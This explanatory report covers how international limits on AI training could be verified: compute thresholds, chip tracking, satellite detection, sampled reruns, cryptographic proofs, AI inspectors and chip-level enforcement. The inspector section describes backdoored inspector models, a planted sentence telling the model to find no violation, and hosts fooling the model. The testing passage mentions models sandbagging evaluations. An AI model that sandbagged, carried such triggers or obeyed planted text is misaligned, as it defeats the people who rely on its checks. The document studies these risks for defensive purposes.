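This count measures how much computation a developer uses, and the amount needed for a given result keeps falling. If better methods cut that amount to a third each year, two years later a developer could make an equally capable model with a ninth of the operations, in about 11 days on the same chips. That run would be far below the limit, so nobody would have to declare it. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit, and each cut would subject more sites to it.

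Proposals differ widely on the initial limit for training compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI. They would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and monitor any group of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would ban training above 10²⁵ operations, and two other plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set the limit at 10²⁷. If training efficiency tripled each year, a limit of 10²⁶ would have to fall to about 10²⁴ within roughly four years to keep out the same models.

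### Counting the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes starting with visits to each declared data centre. Inspectors would count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras to make sure no chips were removed. This needs no new technology. Chips might eventually report their own location, which would spare the host some visits, but current chips are not secure enough for a rival state to trust the reports.

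Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of relying on searches for secret data centres, because a cheat could spread one training run over many buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten propose following every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, and halting production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor.

The chips that companies have already bought are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. About 1.1 million of the rest are in China, and the others belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of them, leaving around a million. The 96-day run would need only 3% of those, although nothing suggests that a single secret buyer holds that many.

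China's own chip industry could also make chips harder to count. Fewer governments have to take part in verification if American export controls keep large numbers of chips in only a few countries, but the controls also give China a reason to make chips in factories that outsiders cannot monitor. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that Chinese firms were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they were allowed to buy while they built up their own supply. He thought the firms were probably many years behind (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

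### What are the chips doing?

A data centre full of AI chips may be training a new model or only running existing ones for customers, which engineers call inference. The two usually look different from outside, because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large sets of corrections to its weights, while a chatbot's answers are short pieces of text. Meters on the power supply and the network could detect such differences.

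A state that wanted to cheat could disguise its patterns of power use. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone would expose a well-resourced cheat, though it would help if inspectors could briefly see the code and learn what pattern each kind of work produces. They think restricting the connections between chips is more promising. An operator might connect chips in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and an outside link that can carry text but not the corrections to the model that training requires. A single group would need about 62 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The restriction would also prevent the owner from using those chips for large training runs that the agreement allowed.

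For declared runs, inspectors need to know that the developer did the work it reported. The European Union, the United States and China already have some form of self-reporting by developers, but the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting cannot replace outside checks. In one such check, the developer records the code, the data and the weights at various points in the run, and the inspector repeats a few segments to see whether the results match the records.

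*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system in which devices on the network capture evidence of what the chips did, and the operator commits to a fixed set of records before inspectors choose which to examine. Because the operator commits first, it cannot prepare honest records only for the parts that inspectors will check.

A small random sample can be effective. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and so must account for 36.5 million chip-days a year. A secret run of 10²⁶ operations would use 8% of them. If re-running the recorded work always exposed a false record, checking 50 chip-days at random would catch the cheating 98% of the time. If better methods later cut the run to a ninth of its size, 50 checks would catch it only 36% of the time, but 340 checks would raise that to 95%.

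Someone has to own the computer that repeats the work. The developer will worry that the computer could leak the model, and the inspector will worry that its owner could rig it. Scher and Thiergart call for a data centre that both sides trust, but acknowledge that this is a demanding requirement. Cryptographic proofs might one day reduce the need for such a data centre.

A developer could also do exactly the work it declared but overstate how long it took. If it reported that each chip managed 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second when the real figure was 4 × 10¹⁴, it would free an eighth of the site's time, or about 4.6 million chip-days a year, which is more than enough for a secret run. Inspectors who repeated the declared work would find nothing false in its results, so they would have to know how fast the work should have gone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues,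 2025) lists working out that speed among the problems that researchers still have to solve.

### Looking for hidden data centres

These checks cover only the sites that inspectors know about. Satellites can find large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat but fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have rows of cooling towers. Smaller sites are harder to spot. A data centre a tenth of that size can use the same sort of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred chips fit inside a shipping container.

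Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test of software that identifies data centres in satellite images. The software found all the data centres above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. This was a single study that included only four small sites, and intelligence agencies may do better.

The next table combines these sizes with the worked example. It assumes that nobody has tried to disguise the site and that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year.

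| Chips at the site | Can satellites find it? | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Same capability two years later | Four years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes | 29 days | 3 days | Under a day |
| 10,000 | Usually | 289 days | 32 days | 4 days |
| 1,000 | Probably not | 8 years | 322 days | 36 days |
| 100 | No | 79 years | 9 years | About a year |

At first, the sites that satellites miss are too small to matter. After four years, a site that looks like a supermarket could produce the same model in just over a month. Deliberate concealment would make missed sites a problem sooner. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a state could not confidently rule out a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though hiding the larger one would be difficult.

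Electricity records would help detect the largest sites, if the host country's power companies shared the data. But a site with 100 chips uses no more power than a medium-sized business, and there are millions of those, so nearly every alert for sites that small would be false.

If tracking kept all new chips from reaching hidden sites, inspectors would have to find only the chips that a cheat had hidden before the agreement began. That stock would shrink as chips failed, but better methods could easily outweigh the loss by getting more out of the remaining chips.

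### People who know

A secret training run also needs engineers, technicians and managers, any of whom might reveal it. Baker and colleagues suggest programmes that reward and protect whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. These methods need much less preparation than new hardware. Defectors have exposed hidden weapons before, as Saddam Hussein's son-in-law did in Iraq.

How well this works depends heavily on how many people know the secret. If each person had a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the rest, a team of 200 would have a 37% chance of keeping the secret for the year, while a team of 20 would have a 90% chance. A government can also make reporting less likely by choosing loyal staff and threatening their families. AI may make cheating easier to hide, because a developer that uses it to write code and run experiments needs fewer people.

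These human sources make up three of the six "layers" in Baker and colleagues' plan. Each is supposed to be able to reveal a violation by itself, so that a cheat would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record what each chip does | Someone may have tampered with the chip or its design |
| Network taps | Copy the data passing between chips | The devices and the analysis need years of development |
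| Power meters and other sensors | Show how hard the chips worked | A cheat may disguise one kind of work as another |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations in confidence | A small, loyal team may say nothing |
| Interviews | Look for inconsistent accounts | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages | Hard to show to other countries |

If each layer had a one-in-five chance of exposing a violation in a given year, the three human layers would together expose it 49% of the time. That is well above the 11% needed in the starting case of the arms-limit model, but just short of the 50% needed when the gain from cheating is larger. All six layers together would expose it 74% of the time. These figures assume that the layers fail independently, but a government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

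### Is any of this ready?

The main reports seem to disagree about how soon governments could use such a system. Scher and Thiergart think states could verify many agreements even if they needed to do so very soon, although most of the technical tools are years away. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect a cheat could get round the three hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress.

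Most of the difference comes from how much access each report assumes inspectors will have. Scher and Thiergart start from a world in which governments badly want an agreement, and they let inspectors do much of what technology cannot. If a host will not let a machine report on its chips, inspectors can monitor the chips in person. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume harder conditions, including armies and intelligence agencies that use the same data centres for secret work. Such a host would not give inspectors free access, so the agreement has to wait for equipment that can check compliance without exposing secrets.

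Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about declared sites because they have a crude fallback, switching off any site where inspectors have doubts. They do not address how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, similarly argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that an agreement to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would then allow the data centres to reopen.

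Inspectors can already check fairly well that a data centre is off, but not that a running one is doing only permitted work. Shutting down data centres is expensive, which makes an agreement more fragile. In the arms-limit model, this expense lowers R, the payoff from cooperation. If R falls from 3 to 2 in the starting case, the required chance of detection rises from 11% to 33%.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends that governments start with an incomplete system for verifying limits on AI, with legal powers and precedents in place, so that they can close its gaps quickly once they want to. It also concludes that, with enough preparation, checking AI that depends on thousands of specialised chips need not be harder than the nuclear verification that states have already managed, but that without preparation the difficulties would probably be worse.

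### What nuclear inspectors can teach

People often suggest an "IAEA for AI". *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for possible AI equivalents of 24 of the agency's safeguards tools, rather than at its overall design. It considers how hard each equivalent would be to build, who would have to cooperate, who would want it and how soon it could start. Three of the tools show how much the answers vary.

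| Nuclear tool | Version for AI | Feasibility | What a cheat could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | Collect model releases, research papers, patents and chip shipments | High | Keep the secret run out of public sources |
| Voluntary reports | Companies publish compute use, incidents and outside audits | Medium | Leave out the secret run |
| Inventory of all nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of all hardware in a data centre | Low | Submit a false list, unless inspectors check it |

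The easiest tools to adopt are also the easiest to evade. An inventory of chips would do the most to enforce a limit on training, but Krawec rates its feasibility low because no international body can compel anyone to submit one. Scher and Thiergart think chips could be counted almost immediately because they assume that governments have already agreed to it. The obstacle to an inventory is therefore mostly political.

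Krawec also recommends copying how the IAEA checks a state's reports against its own inspections and information from other sources. For AI, inspectors could compare a company's hardware list with shipping records, electricity use and a physical count.

Many tools for verifying nuclear agreements do not work for AI. Particles wiped from a laboratory bench can reveal uranium enrichment years later, but a training run leaves none, and a finished model is a file that its owner can copy or delete. An inspector can also count centrifuges without being able to build one, whereas judging what an advanced model can do may require abilities close to the model's own, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). A limit on compute partly avoids this problem, because counting chips is more like counting centrifuges.

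An AI agency would also share the IAEA's political weakness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the IAEA works with states' consent and cannot enforce anything by itself.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), written jointly by American and Chinese researchers, discusses how to turn broad goals into specific claims that one country could check about the other. It divides the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Broadly, inspections and audits seem to belong to the first group, cryptographic evidence to the second, and monitoring built into chips or data centres to the third.

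Shih and colleagues treat the approaches as complementary and say that the methods vary in maturity. They also want the two countries to find ways of doing the research that both can trust. A network tap designed only by American engineers, for example, would look like a spying device to Chinese officials. The paper shows that specialists on both sides can at least discuss the same set of methods, though it does not represent either government's position.

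### Ways around the limit

A cheat with 30,000 chips could put 5,000 in each of six buildings, each drawing about 5 megawatts, which is below the level at which satellites detect data centres well. Training would be slower because the sites have to exchange data over long distances. Losing a fifth of its efficiency this way would lengthen the cheat's training run from 96 days to 120. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to split training across sites with very little loss, so their plans cover small data centres as well as large ones. Tracking chips still works against this tactic, at least for the chips that inspectors know about.

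The developer might also divide the work over time. It could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, stop, and call the next stage a new run. The agreement would therefore have to count all the operations that went into a model, including those used to train any earlier model it was built from. Scher and colleagues set a separate, lower limit of 10²³ operations for post-training, the further training after the main run. Scher and Thiergart add that future agreements may have to cover inference too.

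Limits on training compute would be harder to keep up to date if AI sped up AI research. If it raised the yearly gain in efficiency from threefold to tenfold, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁴ in two years, and a thousand chips could train it in 29 days. A lower limit that took two years to negotiate would be out of date by the time it was signed. Negotiators also couldn't easily tell how fast the limit was becoming outdated, because a country with much better methods would have good reason to keep them secret.

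For this reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict dangerous research as well as large training runs. Limits on research are much harder to verify because a researcher can describe a new method in a few pages and may be able to test it on a few chips. Inspectors could monitor where leading researchers work and interview them, but this would be intrusive and would miss people nobody had thought to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest studying how much such bans would slow the decline in compute needed.

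With better tests of models, the parties would not need a proxy like compute. They could forbid certain abilities and check each model for them. They would first need to confirm that the tested model was the one its owner used, since a cheat could submit a weaker one. Even then, it is easier to show that a model can do something than to show that it can't. A model may fail a test because the testers prompted it badly, or because it deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

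MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work says that AI abilities were still growing faster than evaluators' capacity to test them. It suggests that an agreement to slow development might give evaluators time to catch up. In the meantime, compute remains a useful but imperfect substitute for testing abilities directly. Baker and colleagues warn that inspectors might confirm that a developer obeyed every technical rule without knowing whether the rules prevented the danger.

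### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China, the two governments most important to any such agreement, discussed AI twice in late 2026. After a summit in Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (President Trump prefers this name for AI) and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

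The announcement included no means of verification or enforcement. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) calls the arrangement a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step meant to prevent misunderstandings. Such measures can be useful between rivals, but they do not require either side to limit anything.

Trump made clear that he did not want a limit. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", that it led China by at least a year, and that he was "not looking to open it up". A government that expects to win the AI race sees little benefit in stopping it, and may fear that inspections would help its rival catch up.

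Even the incident channel may carry little information, because the US and Chinese governments would first have to learn more about their own companies. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, points out that no US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government. In China, the agencies with power over companies sometimes lack technical expertise, while many of the experts work at institutes that cannot demand access to the most advanced models.

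Chinese regulators can already inspect training data and algorithms. But Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that current rules do not give an independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory while it develops a model. He thought the most practical subjects for the dialogue to start with were incident reports, uncontrollable AI agents, and misuse by criminals or other private groups.

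Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Bessent said the talks would also aim to share good practice in testing advanced models (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Common tests could eventually help with verification, but exchanging methods does not give either country access to the other's models or results.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported more broadly that Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). China also promised more cooperation on AI in its official account, according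 to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

TechRadar reported that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the military understanding. Monitoring it would be difficult anyway. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons, even after five years of work, because the weapons move around and armies will not reveal how they operate. An inspector might see a drone that waits for a person's approval, but its owner could later remove that requirement with a software update. A limit on training in data centres would be easier to check, but neither summit produced one.

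## Can a party prove compliance without revealing its secrets?

An army that refuses to show a rival how its drones work might still agree to prove one fact about them if the proof revealed nothing else. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible with inspections like that.

Cryptographers have known since the 1980s how to construct zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a mathematical claim is true and reveal nothing else. Physicists have since adapted the idea to nuclear warheads, and computer scientists are trying to apply it to AI.

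### Testing a warhead without seeing it

A treaty that limited all nuclear warheads, including those in storage, would require inspectors to confirm that a closed container holds a real warhead. Firing neutrons through the container would produce an image much like an X-ray, but the image would reveal the weapon's design. Engineers have tried to keep the design hidden with electronics that take the measurement and show only a green or red light. The host then worries that the electronics secretly record the data, while the inspector suspects that the host has rigged the light.

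In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a test that never records the secret image. A source fires neutrons through the object at a row of detectors. Each detector contains droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so it needs no electronics. Dense parts of the warhead block more neutrons, so fewer bubbles form in the detectors behind them.

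Before the inspection, out of the inspector's sight, the host exposes the detectors to neutrons so that they already contain some bubbles. It chooses the number of bubbles in each detector so that a genuine warhead will bring every total to the same figure, say 1,200, which is the number a detector would collect if nothing stood in front of it.

| Detector | Bubbles the host preloads | Added by a genuine warhead | Total | Added by a fake | Total |
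|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 500 | 1,200 | 600 | 1,300 |
| B | 300 | 900 | 1,200 | 900 | 1,200 |
| C | 550 | 650 | 1,200 | 500 | 1,050 |

At this level, chance typically changes the counts by about 35 bubbles, so the fake's totals at A and C would look suspicious. A genuine warhead gives a flat result. The inspector already knew what that would look like, so she learns nothing about the design from seeing it.

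The random variation in the totals must not reveal anything either. The host makes the preloads with neutrons, so they vary by chance too, and the combined variation is the same at every detector. If the host could instead preload exactly 700 bubbles at A and 300 at B, the totals at A would vary less than those at B, and over many tests this would show where the warhead was dense.

A cheating host could prepare detectors that match a fake warhead. To prevent this, the inspector compares the object with a reference warhead and chooses at the last moment which set of detectors to use on each. If the host has prepared one set for the real warhead and one for the fake, it has a 50% chance that the inspector will match them correctly. After five rounds with fresh detectors, its chance of never being caught is about 3%. A wrong match also exposes part of the hidden pattern, which gives the host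 another reason not to cheat.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the method on aluminium and steel cubes hidden under a metal hood. Identical arrangements gave a flat result. The test easily detected a left-right swap and the addition or removal of one steel cube. Replacing a steel cube with an aluminium one gave a weaker signal, which an identical arrangement would produce about 1% of the time. The experiment used no nuclear material and only one viewing angle and one neutron energy. A real inspection would need several of each, because a fake might look right from one side.

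The method shows that two objects are the same, but it can't show that either is a warhead. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues point out in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, that all the objects could be identical empty containers. Inspectors therefore need a reference warhead they already believe is genuine. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes how they might get one by visiting a missile base unannounced and picking a deployed weapon at random. A state that depends on its missiles to deter attack would take a large risk by arming many of them with dummies. Both sides would then have to guard the reference warhead between inspections, and each warhead design would need its own reference.

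Marleau and colleagues also describe ways an honest host could lose secrets. If the warhead were slightly out of position, the edges of its parts would appear in the bubble counts. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the inspector would see the whole preload, which is a negative of the design. Errors too small to notice in one test could add up over many tests and reveal secrets.

### Rerunning parts of a training run

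Proposals to check AI training by rerunning samples of it similarly combine hidden records with last-minute choices. At regular intervals during training, the developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights. It gives the inspector only hashes of the checkpoints and of the code and data used to get from each one to the next. The hashes do not reveal the files, but they commit the developer to one account of the run.

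The inspector then picks segments of the run at random. For each one, the developer brings the starting checkpoint, code and data into a secured facility. A computer there confirms that the files match the hashes, repeats the training and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Only the outcome, match or no match, leaves the facility. Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme like this in 2023.

If 1% of the segments are false, an inspector who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The number of checks she needs depends on the share of false segments and hardly at all on the length of the run. If only 0.1% were false, she would need about 3,000 checks for the same chance.

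For a training run with 100,000 segments, 300 checks would repeat 0.3% of the work. If the run took 10²⁶ operations, 100 H100 chips could do the checks in about 12 weeks. But the developer would have to store 100,000 checkpoints, which would take up a million terabytes if each were 10 terabytes, a plausible size for a large model. Saving a tenth as many would cut the storage by 90% but make each check require ten times as much computation.

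Random checks are unlikely to catch a developer who falsifies only one segment of a training run. A developer could train a forbidden model in secret, then present it as the first checkpoint of a small, legal run. Every later segment would rerun correctly, and a random check of 300 segments out of 100,000 would have only a 0.3% chance of including the false one. Inspectors should therefore always rerun the first segment, from starting weights that the developer could not choose, as well as any segment in which the weights changed unusually fast.

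Even an honest rerun may not match the original exactly, because chips round numbers as they calculate and the result can depend on the order in which they add them. Inspectors must either tolerate small differences, which could let some cheating go undetected, or require the developer to fix the order of every calculation, which can slow training. Another unsolved problem that Baker and colleagues list is how to detect code and data that a developer has designed to fool partial reruns.

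The biggest gap is work that the developer never declared. It has no hashes, so inspectors cannot sample it, just as the neutron test cannot find a warhead that the host never presents for inspection. Reruns are useful only if inspectors also account for the rest of the chips' time and look for hidden sites.

### Proofs instead of reruns

Two rivals may not agree on a facility that neither could rig or steal from. A cryptographic proof could let the developer keep its files on its own premises instead.

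Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Suppose a developer multiplies two tables of numbers, each with 10,000 rows and columns. This takes a trillion multiplications. A checker can multiply both the answer and the original tables by the same random list of numbers and see whether the results agree. The check takes about 300 million multiplications, and a wrong answer would almost certainly fail. Proof systems for AI extend this idea to whole models, and zero-knowledge versions also hide the numbers.

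The largest reported example is FlashProve, a 2026 system from Anthropic. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that it handles a model with 400.7 billion weights while keeping them secret. The model uses about 16 billion of them for each token, a word fragment that language models read and write. By default, a proof covers only one token of the model's output. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that the proving time per graphics processor is 71 to 93 times the time an ordinary eight-processor system takes to read the same text.

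Solberg's system, Sable, proves whole replies from models with about 32 billion weights. This takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the reply, and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, at 341 times the ordinary computing time on a model with 7 billion weights. The tests used different models and machines, so the comparison is only a rough guide to progress. Sable is not zero-knowledge, however, and about 20,000 proofs would give away a secret model's weights.

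FlashProve and Sable also prove how a whole-number version of the model behaves, because ordinary rounding is hard to prove exactly. Sable's version chooses the same next token as the original 86% of the time. An inspector would learn little from a proof about this version if the developer's customers used the original.

Proving how a model was trained is harder. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports zero-knowledge proofs of training for models with up to 13 billion weights. For the largest model, a proof covering 512 tokens takes 131 seconds, and committing to the weights takes roughly half an hour. At that speed, proving an entire training run on 10 trillion tokens would take about 80,000 years. Proving 300 random samples of that size would take 11 hours, plus the time for the commitments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* ranks cryptographic proof of training among the mechanisms that treaties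 need most and that are furthest from ready.

Song also relies on sampling, but to check a model's outputs. The provider runs its ordinary model and proves only randomly chosen pieces of the calculation, allowing for rounding. The default of 315 samples is meant to catch a provider that falsifies at least half of the work. Catching one that falsifies at least a tenth takes 2,073. Many of these samples are needed because the provider's own computer derives the random choice from a hash, so a cheating provider could keep restarting until it got a convenient sample. If an outsider supplies the random choice, 153 samples are enough for a weaker but still strong guarantee at the default threshold of half.

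A failed proof can also reveal secrets. Song shows that if rounding sometimes stops an honest provider from producing a proof, the failures depend on hidden numbers inside the model. Someone who sends enough requests can learn about those numbers by noting which requests fail. The warhead test has a similar weakness, since its results reveal information when the objects don't match.

### Joint calculations and neutral buildings

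Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined secrets without showing them to each other. To hide the number 30, for example, its owner might use a random number to split it into 74 and −44, then give one part to the other party. Neither part alone reveals the number. The parties can add hidden numbers by adding their parts, but multiplying them usually requires exchanging messages, and a language model does billions of multiplications for each token.

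*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a secure computation system that needs about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, a 500-token report would take about 42 hours. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a method that handles a model with 70 billion weights, but those weights are public. Secure computation is better suited to small questions, such as whether two countries' registers list the same chip, though it doesn't stop either country from entering false serial numbers.

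Checking outputs takes much less computation when the checker has the model's weights. *TOPLOC* (Ong et al.) stores a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's internal calculations for every 32 tokens. A checker can recalculate the fingerprint faster than the model produced the text, and the method made no mistakes in the paper's tests. A neutral facility could use it to confirm that a developer's customers are using the same model that evaluators tested, but not to check how the developer trained that model.

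| Method | Largest model reported | Cost | What the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of an output | 400.7 billion weights | 71–93 times the ordinary reading time, per processor | The cryptography, and that customers get the version proved |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | 13 billion | About two minutes per 512 tokens, plus commitments | The cryptography and the choice of samples |
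| Secure multi-party computation | 7 billion, with secret weights | About five minutes per token | The cryptography and the data each party enters |
| Output fingerprints | 8 billion in the reported example | Less than producing the text | Whoever holds the weights |
| Sampled reruns in a neutral data centre | No fixed limit | 0.3–3% of the run in the example above | The building, its computers and its staff |

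For an agreement in the next few years, sampled reruns look the most practical, because they work on models of any size and add little to the cost of training. But rival states have no such data centre yet. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) predicts that a neutral intermediary would be politically difficult, because a model's owner would have to give up some control over how others evaluate it. States could reduce this problem by starting with a small facility that has enough chips to rerun the samples, far fewer than the developer used for training.

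### An AI inspector that forgets

Reruns and proofs can settle whether a developer did a particular calculation, but not whether a laboratory is studying a virus to make a vaccine or a weapon, or whether a company's experiments are an attempt to get around a ban. Somebody has to read the records to judge that, and a human inspector will remember any secrets she reads.

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, suggest using an AI model to check compliance. The parties agree on the model, its instructions, the data it may read and the answers it may give. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data safely. The model reads the company's code and database, and can answer only "YES" or "NO". Reading does not change the model's weights, so wiping the machine's working memory afterwards should erase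 its copy of the company's secrets. In an extreme version, the parties build the model into a chip, compare X-rays of the chip with its blueprint, and run it inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

Duddu and He built a working version using models with 7 to 9 billion weights, running inside hardware that isolates them from the rest of the computer. These models wrote free text, unlike the yes-or-no inspector. Without further protection, they revealed sensitive details in 49–100% of their answers to hostile questions. Extra training and a second model that checked and rewrote the answers cut this to 0–4%.

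That is a large improvement, but a treaty inspector might face many hostile questions. If each question had a 1% chance of exposing a secret, 100 questions would have about a 63% chance of exposing at least one. The same type of model was also used both to filter the answers and to check them for paraphrased secrets, so the filter and the check may have missed the same leaks.

### Who trains the inspector?

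A host that trained the model could teach it to answer "compliant" whenever a certain phrase appeared in the files. If the inspecting state trained it, the host would fear hidden instructions too. Nobody can yet examine a large model's weights well enough to rule out such a backdoor. Shumailov and colleagues assume that somebody has already checked the model and found no backdoor.

The parties could choose a model with public weights, so that both could test it for as long as they liked. But the host could then practise on its own copy until it found files that fooled the model. Keeping the model secret would make this harder, but the host would have less reason to trust it. Scher and Thiergart say that an AI evaluator trusted by both sides could check complex properties without exposing secrets, but that this depends on the technology developing favourably.

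Alternatively, the inspecting state could bring its own model, with the restricted output protecting the host. The inspecting state would know how it had trained the model, and the host would know that only one word could leave the machine. The model could still secretly answer a different question from the agreed one, for example by outputting "violation" if the host owns more than 100,000 chips. But the inspecting state would then be making false accusations, and it could no longer use that answer for real violations. Both states would also depend on the hardware, the host to be sure that nothing else leaves the machine and the inspecting state to be sure that its own model is running.

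The host also controls which files the model sees. It could leave out the incriminating ones, or hide a sentence in a report telling the model to find no violation. Inspectors could check the files against hashes the host submitted earlier, and plant test cases with known violations to see whether the model catches them. Neither precaution would reveal a project the host had kept out of its records from the start.

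When a question has an exact answer, an ordinary program can check it more reliably than an AI model. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini-1.5-Flash to check solutions to a colouring puzzle directly, and it recognised only 14% of the correct ones. It did better when it wrote code to check them. Today's models are far better, but a short program can do this check without error.

### What a yes or no gives away

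A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, but 20 answers can distinguish about a million possibilities. Suppose an inspector can name any number and ask whether a laboratory's largest training run used more operations than that. If she knows only that the run used between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, she can work out the total to within about 4% from seven answers.

The answer to a fixed question about compliance reveals much less. If the inspector is already 99% sure that the laboratory is obeying the limit, the answer gives her only about 0.08 bits of information on average. The agreement should therefore fix the questions in advance and limit how often she can ask them. It should also fix when the answer arrives, because if a model takes longer to process some files, the delay could reveal something about them. Duddu and He prevent this by making every answer take the same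 amount of computing.

If the machine's verdict is "violation", the host will probably deny it, and the inspecting state cannot give reasons or show its allies the evidence, because the machine has erased what it read. To allow disputes to be settled, the host could keep a sealed copy of the files and give the inspector their hashes, so that a panel from both countries could examine the disputed part. The host would have to agree to this before the first inspection, because it would have a strong reason to refuse after failing one.

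## Can computer chips enforce an agreement?

A laboratory that expects to fail an inspection can shut the inspectors out and keep training, but it would gain much less if its chips stopped working a few weeks later. Some researchers therefore want to build parts of an agreement into the chips.

Hardware can provide information for monitoring, for example by sending a signed statement of where a chip is or what software it has loaded. It can also slow or stop a chip that has no permission to run. In the arms-limit model, the first function raises q, the chance of detection, while the second lowers T, the gain from cheating. In the case where the gain from cheating was large and punishment did little harm, no amount of monitoring could sustain the agreement. If hardware cut T from 12 to 5 in that case, a 44% yearly chance of detection would be enough to sustain it.

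Companies already sell chips that can report information about themselves, but nobody has yet built one that could reliably prevent a determined government from using it.

### One chip's working life

Suppose the United States and China have banned undeclared training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and a data centre installs a new AI chip. When the chip starts, a process called secure boot checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware, the basic software that controls the chip. If the manufacturer didn't sign the firmware, the chip won't load it. Without this step, the later checks would be unreliable, because altered firmware could report whatever its author wanted.

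Attestation lets an outsider see the result of a check on a chip's firmware and settings. In Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, a program on the host computer collects measurements of these, signed by the chip. An Nvidia server compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. Fleet Intelligence offers this for Nvidia's two newest generations of chip, but not for the H100's generation. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has changed its firmware, but not whether the chip is training a forbidden model. A treaty partner would also have to trust Nvidia's server.

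Large training runs also use thousands of chips at once. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cautions that the protected mode of current AI chips does not yet support work spread over several chips. Intel does list attestation of multiple Nvidia H100s or newer B200s, but this does not show that anyone can attest a whole training run.

The location check relies on the speed of light. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres and the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A reply that fast to a server in Singapore could not come from a chip in mainland China. The owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. To fake a nearby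 location, a smuggler would have to copy the chip's private key onto a machine near the server.

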